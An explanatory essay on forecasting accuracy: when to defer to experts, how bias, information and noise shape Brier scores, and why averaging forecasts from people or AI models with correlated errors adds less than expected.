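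Much of what the limited model learned from the market seems to have been analysis of public records that the richer model had already done. Shimao expresses this as an identity. The information a limited investor gets from a price equals what someone who had done all the feasible analysis of public data would still learn from it, plus the part of that analysis that the price passes on. These two quantities can move in opposite directions. In Shimao's numerical model of a market, as advanced AI spread among traders, prices revealed about 13% less to someone who could do the full analysis and about 36% more to someone who couldn't.

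The earnings comparison doesn't isolate the effect of processing, because the limited model had shorter histories as well as simpler methods. The 0.14% doesn't isolate the effect of new evidence either, since an even better model might have extracted some of it from public records. The gains are small for both models.

### When to defer

People who know they are not perfect reasoners have to decide whose probabilities to rely on. In philosophy, an "expert function" is any set of probabilities that someone should defer to. Pettigrew and Titelbaum's *Deference Done Right* (2014) lists several candidates, including those of highly rational people, objective chances and a person's own future beliefs. Under the simplest rule of deference, Reflection, someone who learns that the expert gives an event a 70% probability should give it 70% too. Lewis's Principal Principle is a rule of this kind, with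 objective chance as the expert.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, argue that Reflection is too demanding. The best-informed person in a room, the expert, may not be sure that they are the expert. Someone who learns who the expert is and what they think then knows something the expert doesn't, and so can't adopt all of the expert's opinions. A popular fix is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. But this allows deference to people who are reliably wrong. Suppose that one of two possibilities is true, and that whichever it is, the expert gives it only 20%. Someone who gives each possibility 50% is always closer to the truth, yet counts as deferring to the expert under the revised rule, because an expert who learned that they were the expert would work out the answer.

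Dorst and colleagues propose that a person defers to an expert if, for any decision, the person would rather let the expert make it for them, using the expert's probabilities, than make it themselves. They prove that this is equivalent to a rule they call Total Trust, under which a person who learns that the expert's estimate of any uncertain quantity is at least some number should have an estimate at least that high. They also prove that a person totally trusts an expert exactly when they expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as their own on every proper measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari, 2023) gives a shorter proof that scores all of a person's estimates together.

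The words "every proper measure" are essential. Dorst and colleagues construct a case in which someone expects an expert to get a better Brier score on every proposition, but should still not trust the expert in this sense. A better Brier score is therefore not enough to justify letting an advisor make every decision.

Trusting an expert is also different from copying them. *local trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong based on the same work, describes Alice, a slightly overconfident forecaster. A listener who starts at 40% for rain moves to 70% when Alice says 75%. Before hearing her forecast, the listener would still rather let Alice place any bet on rain than place it themselves, but would do even better by hearing the forecast and adjusting for her overconfidence.

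The adjustment can be large. In another version, the listener starts at 50%, and Alice says 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. Copying Alice improves the listener's Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16, but a listener who knows her habits can improve it to zero.

Copying is especially harmful for people who have evidence of their own. The doctor who adopted the haematologist's 74% would ignore the scan and score 0.192, worse than the 0.16 from the scan alone. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a "total evidence" account of when to defer to AI systems, on which users weigh a system's output together with everything else they know. It argues that this also preserves users' own expertise, because they stay engaged with the question.

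A perfect reasoner has no reason to defer to an advisor who has no evidence beyond the reasoner's own. The advisor's forecast adds no information about the outcome, so the reasoner expects it to score worse than their own forecast unless the two are the same. Deferring makes sense for people who think the advisor may have evidence they lack, or who doubt their own reasoning.

### When people with the same evidence disagree

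Suppose the doctor's scan and the haematologist's blood test are both positive, so the doctor says 80% and the haematologist says 74%. If each knows how the other's test works, each can infer the other's result from the other's estimate, and both move to 92%, which is higher than either started with.

Robert Aumann proved a general version of this in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people start from the same prior probabilities, they can't hold different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Their common knowledge narrows the possibilities to a set of situations, and each person's private evidence divides that set into smaller groups. If it is common knowledge that one person's probability is 70%, that person would say 70% in every group, so the average over the whole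 set is also 70%. The other person's probability must equal the average over the same set, calculated from the same prior, so it is 70% too.

Perfect reasoners who share a prior and all their evidence agree before they speak. If two people with the same evidence disagree, either they started from different priors or at least one of them made a mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether different priors can be equally reasonable. If they can, an advisor may give a different probability from the reasoner's without correcting a mistake.

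The debate about "peer disagreement" mostly concerns mistakes. In a well-known example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Dorst and colleagues describe two extreme answers. The "right reasons" view, which they attribute to Michael Titelbaum, says the friend who added correctly should keep their answer, because the bill still supports it. The "conciliationist" view, which they attribute to Adam Elga, says both should end up with the same opinion. Their own theory of deference permits both answers and everything in between.

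The case for conciliation is that the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure as the one who didn't. Suppose each gets such sums right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Once they disagree, each has slightly less than a 50% chance of being right. Someone who stays 95% confident is then badly overconfident, even though the other friend has no evidence beyond the same bill. The right-reasons view works better for anyone who can tell that they added correctly, but neither friend can tell without checking the sum again. A person who never made mistakes, and knew it, could hear the other answer and stay 100% confident.

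## Why can advice without new evidence still help real people?

Advice without new evidence can help real people by closing the gap between the probabilities they state and the ones their evidence supports. The average squared gap has two parts:

average squared gap = (average gap)² + variance of the gap

The first part is bias. Someone who overestimates every chance by 10 percentage points loses 0.01 per question on the Brier score. The second part is scatter. Someone who is 10 points too high on half of their questions and 10 points too low on the rest loses the same amount, despite having no bias. The doctor who relied on memory for the scan's record made scatter errors, with estimates 15 points too high after a positive scan and 15 too low after a negative one.

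Bias is simple to correct once someone has noticed it, because the same adjustment works for every question. To correct scatter, an advisor has to know which judgments are too high and which are too low, or find a way to make the errors cancel.

### Two coins and an irrelevant toss

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates these errors with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster states the probability that both tosses land heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should say 25%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

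Now suppose the researcher tells her the results of two tosses, but only one belongs to the game and she doesn't realise the other is unrelated. She says 100% if she hears "heads, heads" and 0% otherwise. The two game tosses and the unrelated toss can land in eight equally likely ways. In one of them she says 100% and the event doesn't happen, and in another she says 0% and it does. Her expected score is therefore 2/8 = 0.25, worse than if she had ignored both reports. She has no bias, since she says 100% a quarter of the time and the event happens a quarter of the time.

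Her score can improve in several steps:

| What the forecaster does | What she says | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Treats both reported tosses as real | 100% or 0% | 0.250 |
| Ignores both reports | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Recalibrates her original forecasts | 50% or 17% | 0.167 |
| Weighs both reports, not knowing which one counts | 50%, 25% or 0% | 0.156 |
| Knows which report counts | 50% or 0% | 0.125 |

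When she says 100%, one game toss has landed heads and the other is still unknown, so recalibration changes her forecast to 50%. She says 0% in six of the eight cases, and the event happens in one of those six, so recalibration changes 0% to 17%. The expected score is then 1/4 × 0.25 + 3/4 × (1/6 × 5/6) = 0.167. An advisor could make these corrections from her track record, without hearing about any toss.

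If she knows that one report is irrelevant but not which one, she should say 50% after two heads and 0% after two tails. After one of each, the relevant toss is equally likely to be the head or the tail, so she should say 25%. The expected score is 1/4 × 0.25 + 1/2 × 0.1875 = 0.156. This beats recalibration because she originally said 0% both after one head and after no heads. An advisor who hears only her conclusion can't tell these cases apart, so an advisor who also hears her reasons can help her more.

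Both corrections rely on a fact about the game, that one of the reports is irrelevant, and need no new evidence about the current tosses. She may have known this fact and overlooked it, or she could have suspected it from her record, since she was right only half the time when she said 100%.

The last step is harder to classify as better reasoning or new evidence. Nothing in the current round shows which report counts, but a forecaster can work it out from earlier rounds if the researcher always gives the reports in the same order. Whenever the event happens and one report is "tails", that report must be the irrelevant one. This occurs in one round out of eight on average. An advisor who points out which report counts is therefore only improving the reasoning of a forecaster who has watched many rounds, but is giving a newcomer new evidence. The remaining 0.125 comes from the game toss that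 nobody has reported.

### The bias-information-noise model

Nobody can list the equally likely cases for real events, so Satopää and colleagues built a statistical model called BIN, which estimates bias, information and noise from many forecasts and outcomes.

The model assumes that an event happens when a hidden quantity Z* is above zero. Z* is the sum of everything relevant to the event, including things that have not happened yet. It has a normal distribution with variance 1, and its average matches how often such events occur. Each forecaster has an impression of Z*, called Z, which is also normally distributed. The three parameters compare the two:

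- Bias, μ, is the average of Z minus the average of Z*.
- Information, γ, is the covariance of Z with Z*. It runs from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect foresight).
- Noise, δ, is the variance of Z minus γ, which is the variation in the forecaster's impression that has nothing to do with the outcome.

The forecaster then states the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. This would be the right probability if Z had no bias or noise, and the model assumes that forecasters believe it has none. Forecasters who knew of their bias and noise would correct for them. Their forecasts would then look exactly like those of an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with less information, namely γ²/(γ + δ). This is also the most that recalibration can achieve.

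The three parameters don't correspond exactly to an advisor's two kinds of edge. Information covers only the evidence forecasters use, so it also rises when they start using evidence they already had. Noise includes belief in irrelevant signals, and recognising these may take outside knowledge, as with the unrelated toss. The model also counts overconfidence as noise rather than bias, because random scatter pushes forecasts too close to 0% and 100%.

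### What reduced the error in forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran tournaments in which university teams competed to forecast world events. One question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The Good Judgment Project, a team which included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, used the tournaments to test ways of improving forecasts. It randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. It also placed the top 2% of each year's forecasters, the "superforecasters", in elite teams for the following year.

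Satopää and colleagues applied the BIN model to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. They compared each pair of groups on a shared set of 87 to 191 yes-or-no questions, coded so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo.

| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained and trained | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
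| Teams: untrained and trained | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Trained people: alone and in teams | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The percentages are shares of the first group's expected error. They come from the model, so they don't add up to the observed drop in the score.

Noise reduction contributed most in every comparison. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to correct biases such as ignoring how often similar events happen. The result depends partly on how the model defines noise, since training that makes people less overconfident counts as reducing it. Satopää and colleagues also acknowledge that the noise term could include patterns the model fails to describe, although the model recovered the right values from simulated data.

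Only the training comparisons come close to isolating advice without new evidence. Team members shared news articles as well as arguments, so some of their improvement came from new evidence. The superforecasters were selected for their accuracy, so their lead reflects their existing ability as well as their methods. In a talk also titled *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää reported that the superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. This suggests that good reasoning can outweigh extra evidence, though differences in how the two groups' forecasts were combined may have contributed to the gap.

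Untrained individuals were in much the same position as the forecaster who trusted the irrelevant toss. The status quo changed on about 19% of the questions, so anyone who had known this figure and given it as their forecast every time would have scored about 0.15, better than the 0.21 that untrained individuals scored.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how much better they could have done with the same information. Their estimated bias was 0.46, their information 0.34 and their noise 0.91. With these values, the model's formula gives a Brier score of about 0.24. Perfect recalibration would lower it to about 0.145, and removing all the bias and noise would lower it to about 0.12. So an ideal advisor without new evidence could remove roughly half of their error. These figures are approximate because the formula overstates the errors people actually made.

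Satopää and colleagues give higher figures for what is achievable, attributing about 50% of this group's possible improvement to noise, 33% to bias and 16% to information. But these are shares of the improvement needed to get from the group's actual performance to perfect foresight. Removing noise helps more when someone also has complete information, and the shares average over the different orders in which the three could improve. So they don't mean that removing bias and noise alone would eliminate 83% of the error.

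### Language models given the same news

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the BIN model to study copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model. They trained the copies on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding each copy according to a different proper scoring rule, and then tested them on 965 other questions. Each copy saw the same summaries of news from before the forecast date and answered each question five times.

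The original model had a Brier score of 0.186. The copies trained on the Brier score and the logarithmic score both improved to 0.165. The Brier-trained copy gained mostly in information, with little change in noise, while the log-trained copy was the least noisy of the trained copies. This difference persisted when Turtel and colleagues retrained both copies from three random starting points.

The Brier-trained copy had the same news summaries as the original model, so its extra "information" came from using that evidence better. The copy had learned from the outcomes of other questions, much as a doctor learns from other patients. The experiment covered only one language model and one set of questions, so the link between a scoring rule and a type of improvement may not hold elsewhere.

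### Less than an hour of training

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the training used in the tournaments' first two years. In about 45 minutes, it taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, and watch for overconfidence and other common errors. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate education.

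On questions that stayed open for at least a month, training improved the Brier scores of people working alone from 0.20 to 0.18 in the middle of the first year's questions, and from 0.195 to 0.18 in the second year. These scores are half the original figures, which use Brier's 0-to-2 scale. Both calibration and resolution improved.

In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tracked the effect of the training over all four years. Trained individuals' Brier scores were 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than untrained individuals' in successive years, counting only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. Because people could choose which questions to answer, Chang and colleagues also compared scores relative to the average for each question, and the trained group was significantly better every year.

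Some of this improvement may have come from new evidence, since someone who returns to a question can use later news. In the first year, trained forecasters made 1.58 forecasts per question on average, compared with 1.35 for untrained ones, and Chang and colleagues found that the extra forecasts accounted for part of their advantage. But Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after they allowed for when people forecast and how often they updated. The BIN estimates also show no difference in information between trained and untrained individuals 30 days before the outcome. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from better reasoning.

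In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts based on comparison classes (sets of similar past events) were the most accurate. The course's political principles, such as considering who holds power and what they want, had no clear link with accuracy. But forecasters chose when to tick each box, and events with obvious precedents may simply be easier to forecast.

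An advisor who knew nothing about world politics could also have improved some of the tournament forecasts with a very simple correction. During the first fifth of the period a question was open, people who said they were 100% sure were right only about 70% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, changing those forecasts to 70% would have lowered their average Brier score from 0.30 to 0.21.

### A formula that copies the judge

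Advisors can sometimes improve a person's judgments without knowing any outcomes. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) re-examined ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's own ratings from those scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

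The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.31. The formula weighs the scores as the psychologist usually does, but it never gets tired, bored or distracted. The difference follows from an equation used in this field:

judge's accuracy = formula's accuracy × judge's consistency + accuracy the formula misses

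Consistency is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula's predictions. For the typical psychologist it was 0.77, so the first term was 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24. The second term, about 0.04, came from useful patterns that a linear formula can't capture. Replacing the psychologist with the formula loses those patterns, so it helps only if the psychologist's inconsistency lowers accuracy more than the patterns raise it. Here it did, but only slightly. Goldberg also found that the formulas did better than the psychologists on new patients.

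The advantage is common. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with about 320,000 judgments. The average correlation with the truth was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for linear formulas fitted to their judgments. Experience doesn't seem to remove the difference, since Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) found that such formulas were more accurate than both novices and experts.

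These correlations measure how well judgments separate one case from another, so they resemble resolution rather than the Brier score. A formula that copies a judge would also copy any tendency the judge has to rate everyone too high. Someone with outcome data could correct that tendency and also choose better weights. In Goldberg's data, the best possible linear formula had a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for a formula that copied the typical psychologist.

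### Two guesses from one person

People can also reduce their own noise by making a second guess and averaging it with the first. If each guess has bias b and random error with variance s², and the random errors have correlation r, then

expected squared error of the average = b² + s²(1 + r)/2

If the random errors in two guesses are independent, averaging the guesses removes half of the noise. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it removes only a tenth. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias in either case, because both guesses share it.

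A second guess helps more when it doesn't just repeat the first. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people factual questions twice and found that the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either one. The benefit was larger when people waited three weeks between guesses. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, got a similar effect without the wait by asking people to assume their first guess was wrong and think of reasons why.

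This technique can also reduce bias if it leads people to reason differently. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a positive test is four times as likely in patients who have it. The correct probability after a positive test is 31%. Someone who forgets how rare the disease is might say 80%, then reconsider, ignore the test, and say 10%. The average, 45%, is closer to 31% than either guess. In *Adaptive Information Search and Judgment Strategies in Solitary and Competitive Tasks*, Phillips (2014) found that asking people to reconsider problems of this type made them change strategy, and that averaging their biased answers brought them closer to the correct one.

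### How the gain runs out

All these methods help less as the user improves. Because the Brier score squares errors, someone whose errors are a fifth as large can gain only a twenty-fifth as much. In the BIN estimates, removing all bias and noise would cut the expected error of untrained individuals by about half, but that of superforecasters, who had less of both, by less than a quarter.

The evidence from training is less clear because a short course leaves many errors uncorrected, even in good forecasters. Chang and colleagues found that the effect of training depended on cognitive ability in the first year but not in later years. They suggested that the most able trained forecasters may have been reaching a ceiling in that first year. Satopää and colleagues found that training helped teams at least as much as individuals, even though the teams were more accurate to begin with. Both groups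 still made enough reasoning errors for training to help.

Goldberg's data include a case where a formula fitted to judgments did not improve on them. He averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient and fitted a linear formula to the averages. The averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for the formula. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency in the ratings, so the formula had little left to remove, and it lost the useful patterns that the psychologists had seen.

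## How much do more opinions add?

Goldberg's psychologists had all seen the same questionnaire scores, so averaging their ratings improved accuracy by cancelling out errors rather than adding evidence. The more similar people's errors are, the less they cancel out. When people have separate evidence, averaging still helps, but other methods can produce more accurate estimates from the same opinions.

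### Why averaging works

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and two people say 60% and 90%. Their avoidable errors (the squared distances from 70%) are 0.01 and 0.04, or 0.025 on average. The average of their forecasts is 75%, which has an avoidable error of only 0.0025. The difference, 0.0225, is exactly the squared distance of each forecast from 75%. In general,

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

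where the spread is the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their average. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, credit this identity to a 1994 paper on neural networks by Krogh and Vedelsby. To prove it, write each person's error as their distance from the average plus the average's own error. When these sums are squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish, because the distances from an average add up to zero.

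The spread is never negative, so a group's average forecast never has a worse Brier score than the average of its members' scores. But more disagreement doesn't necessarily make a group more accurate. If a third person joins and says 0%, the spread rises from 0.0225 to 0.14, but the average individual error rises even more, so the group's error rises from 0.0025 to 0.04. Douven (2026) gives the same warning in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* and cites forecasting data in which groups with more spread had larger errors.

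The mean forecast also doesn't always beat most of the group. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) found that it beat the majority of participants in only 67% of forecasts. A few people with very large errors can raise the average individual error, so the mean forecast can have a smaller error than that average and still be less accurate than most people's forecasts.

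### Opinions on opposite sides of the truth

Averaging two estimates helps most when they fall on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006) call "bracketing" in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. Suppose again that the true chance is 70%, and that two people are each wrong by 10 percentage points. If they say 60% and 80%, their average is exactly right, but if both say 80%, their average is still 10 points too high. This follows from the identity, because for errors of a given size, the spread is largest when the errors point in opposite directions.

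When two estimates fall on the same side of the truth, their average lies between them, so it can't be closer to the truth than the better estimate. When they fall on opposite sides, the average is closer than the better estimate as long as the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

Two forecasts of a yes-or-no event can bracket its probability, with one too high and the other too low. They can't bracket its outcome, which counts as either 0% or 100%, because no forecast can go beyond those limits. So when two people disagree about a single event, one of them will score better than their average. The benefit of averaging shows up only over many events, which may make it hard to notice. In Larrick and Soll's experiments, people often assumed that averaging two estimates would do no better than picking one at random. Fewer people made this mistake when the bracketing was easier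 to see.

### A hundred opinions can be worth three

Suppose that everyone's errors have variance s², and that any two people's errors have correlation r. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part, with variance rs², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging k opinions divides the private part by k but leaves the shared part as it was:

error variance of the average = rs² + (1 − r)s²/k

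With k = 2, this is the formula for two guesses from one person. The average of n independent opinions has an error variance of s²/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent opinions the k correlated ones are worth:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind, mainly for normally distributed errors, and calls them "remarkably low".

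| Opinions | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.3 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

If the correlation r between people's errors is 0.3, someone would do better to ask four people with unrelated errors than a hundred people with correlated ones. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) points out that errors can be correlated because people use the same sources or similar methods. If a hundred people read the same mistaken news report, averaging their forecasts reduces the error from their individual misreadings but not the error from the reporter's mistake. Any bias that everyone shares would also remain.

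### Panels of AI models

AI models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their errors tend to be similar. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were only as useful as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of nine independent models with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the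 time.

A majority vote can also do worse than the best model. In a test reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84.3% of questions right, and the best model alone got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

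Correlations are harder to interpret for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people in a crowd.

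But Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so every model's error includes the same unpredictable part of the outcome. Two perfect forecasters who both say 50% for a coin toss have identical errors on this measure, although neither has made a mistake. The figure of 0.77 therefore reflects both shared mistakes and this unpredictability. The models did share some mistakes, since all three overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

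Consulting more copies of an AI system doesn't provide more evidence if they all have the same sources. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) reviews research on sources that copy from one another, whose agreement should not count as independent confirmation. Giving each system different material may help more. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents with separate evidence avoided herding and revised their forecasts more substantively than agents that all had the same evidence. It also reports that discussion made groups of different models more accurate, but not groups made up of one model.

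### When two 70% forecasts make 84%

Suppose two people start at even odds on an event, and each moves to 70% after seeing some evidence. Each person's evidence is 7/3 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, someone who saw both would multiply the odds by 7/3 twice, from 1:1 to 49:9, or about 84%. If the two people had read the same report, the right answer would still be 70%. Averaging their forecasts gives 70% in both cases.

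The correct pooled probability also depends on the probability each person started with. If both had started at 90%, each would have seen evidence against the event, and the pooled probability would be 38%, far below either forecast.

Over many events, averaging gains part of what is available. Suppose both people always receive independent evidence of this strength, sometimes for the event and sometimes against it:

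| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 0.210 |
| Average of the two | 0.193 |
| Correct pooling | 0.181 |

Averaging two opinions captures a little under 60% of the possible improvement. When the two agree, which happens 58% of the time, their average is too cautious.

Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, built a general theory of such cases. In their theory, every forecaster is calibrated, and forecasters disagree because each uses a different part of the evidence. Older models treated disagreement as measurement error. Forecasters can use different parts of the evidence even when they all have access to the same evidence. For example, 416 students guessed people's weights from the same photographs, but each could have paid attention to different features.

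In this framework, the variance of a person's forecasts measures how much information they use. Someone who knows only the base rate forecasts it every time, while someone who knows more can move further from it. The covariance between two people's forecasts measures how much their information overlaps.

The framework also shows why a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never the best way to combine them. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. Averaging forecasts that differ reduces the variance more than the covariance, so the average varies too little to be calibrated. In the example above, the average's covariance with the outcome is 0.04, which is 1.72 times its variance of 0.0232. The combined forecast should therefore be 1.72 times as far from 50% as the average is, which turns 70% into 84%.

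This correction, called extremising, moves an average further from the starting point, usually towards 0 or 1. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), it should generally be larger when there are more forecasters with more diverse information, and smaller when they collaborate or share sources. Extremising the forecasts of two people who had read the same report would count the report twice, a mistake called correlation neglect. If the report justified a forecast of 70%, moving it to about 84% would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.231.

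*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) covers cases between these extremes. If k experts start from even odds and all give the same forecast, the pooled log odds are k/(1 + (k − 1)r) times one expert's log odds, where r is now the correlation between the experts' log odds given the outcome. This multiplier also has a limit of 1/r as k grows. Two people who both say 70% justify a forecast of 84% if r is 0 and 76% if r is 0.5. With r at 0.5, even a thousand people who all say 70% justify only 84%, the same as two independent people.

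### What averages, markets and Bayesian methods do

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, examines how methods of combining forecasts work. It applies the BIN model, which divides forecasting errors into bias, missing information and noise, to forecasts from the IARPA tournaments. For untrained individuals, with 30 days to go, averaging improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Less noise improved the score by about 0.07, but more bias and less information worsened it by about 0.02.

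The extra bias comes from the limits of the probability scale. Random errors can move a forecast of 95% far down but at most 5 points up, so averaging noisy forecasts pulls the result towards 50%. Satopää and colleagues largely avoided this by converting probabilities to a scale without limits, averaging there, and converting back.

They also tested a Bayesian method that doesn't need past outcomes. It estimates how much of the disagreement must be noise and allows for the rest to reflect separate evidence. It usually extremises the average, and does so more when the crowd is larger. In a prediction market, traders combine the opinions themselves, because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it.

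| Method, for untrained individuals | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | Slightly worse | Slightly worse | Much better |
| Averaging on the scale without limits | About the same | About the same | Much better |
| Bayesian method | Better | Better | Much better |
| Prediction market | Better | Better | Better |

Of these methods, the markets gained the most and were best at extracting information. Only the second year's markets had a suitable comparison group, so this result is based on less data than the others. Market prices may also have been more up to date, since the study carried forward each individual's last forecast until they changed it.

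Simple averages of untrained individuals' forecasts improved only slightly as the crowd grew to as many as 75 people, as one would expect if their errors were correlated. The Bayesian method benefited more from larger crowds. For distant events, it gained more from reducing bias than from merging information, probably because forecasters had little separate evidence about them.

For superforecasters, plain averaging did about as well as any other method. They worked in teams and shared what they found, so most of their remaining disagreement was probably noise. The Bayesian method can treat this noise as separate evidence. When Satopää and colleagues applied it to groups drawn almost entirely from one team, it did worse than averaging on the scale without limits.

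### Why no rule is always safe

Suppose one forecaster says 70% and another says 60%, and both are perfectly calibrated. If the first knows everything the second knows and more, the right answer is 70%. If the reverse is true, it is 60%. If they started from even odds and have independent evidence, it is 78%. The forecasts are the same in all three cases, so a rule that uses only these two numbers must be wrong in at least two of them. In the first two cases, the rule will have a worse expected Brier score than the better-informed forecaster unless it gives that forecaster's number.

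Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a stronger result for yes-or-no decisions scored by how often they are right. For any fixed rule that turns calibrated forecasts into a decision, there are situations in which the rule does worse than even the least accurate forecaster, unless it essentially always follows the same forecaster. Ruling out such situations requires knowing something about how the forecasts relate.

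Their proof gives a recipe for building such situations. Here is one for the rule "average the two forecasts and diagnose illness if the result is above 50%", with 34 patients:

| Patients | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Average | Ill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 60% | No |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | 90% | Yes |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 70% | Yes |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 60% | No |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | 90% | Yes |
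| 2 | 40% | 100% | 70% | Yes |

Both forecasters are calibrated. For instance, the first gives 15 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 12 of them are. Relying on either forecaster alone would result in 5 misdiagnoses among the 34 patients, but averaging their forecasts would result in 6. Each forecaster's probabilities are right on average, but not for the patients on whom the two disagree.

Under the theorem, the only safe exception to following one forecaster is to switch to another who says 0% or 100%, because a calibrated forecaster who is certain is always right. The theorem doesn't apply in the same form to the Brier score. By the averaging identity, the average of several forecasts never scores worse than the worst forecaster, though it can easily score worse than the best.

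### Learning from past outcomes

A record of past cases can supply the missing knowledge. In the example with 34 patients, the record would show that whenever one forecaster says 80% and the other says 40%, the patient is healthy. Anyone who knew this could diagnose all 34 correctly. According to Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, combining forecasts can succeed if the forecasts are independent or if people know how the forecasts and outcomes are related, which they can learn from data.

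Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, studied weighted combinations of two models' forecasts, using ForecastBench, a collection of AI forecasts of real events. They formed 1,121 pairs of models, leaving out the strongest model in each comparison group. For each pair, they learned weights from about half of the questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination did at least as well as both models in 95.7% of pairs, while a plain average did so in 65.7%.

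In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair also matched or beat the strongest model. But Peng, Luo and colleagues identified these pairs from the test results, and only 28% of all pairs did that well. The random split may also have helped, because it could put closely related questions on both sides.

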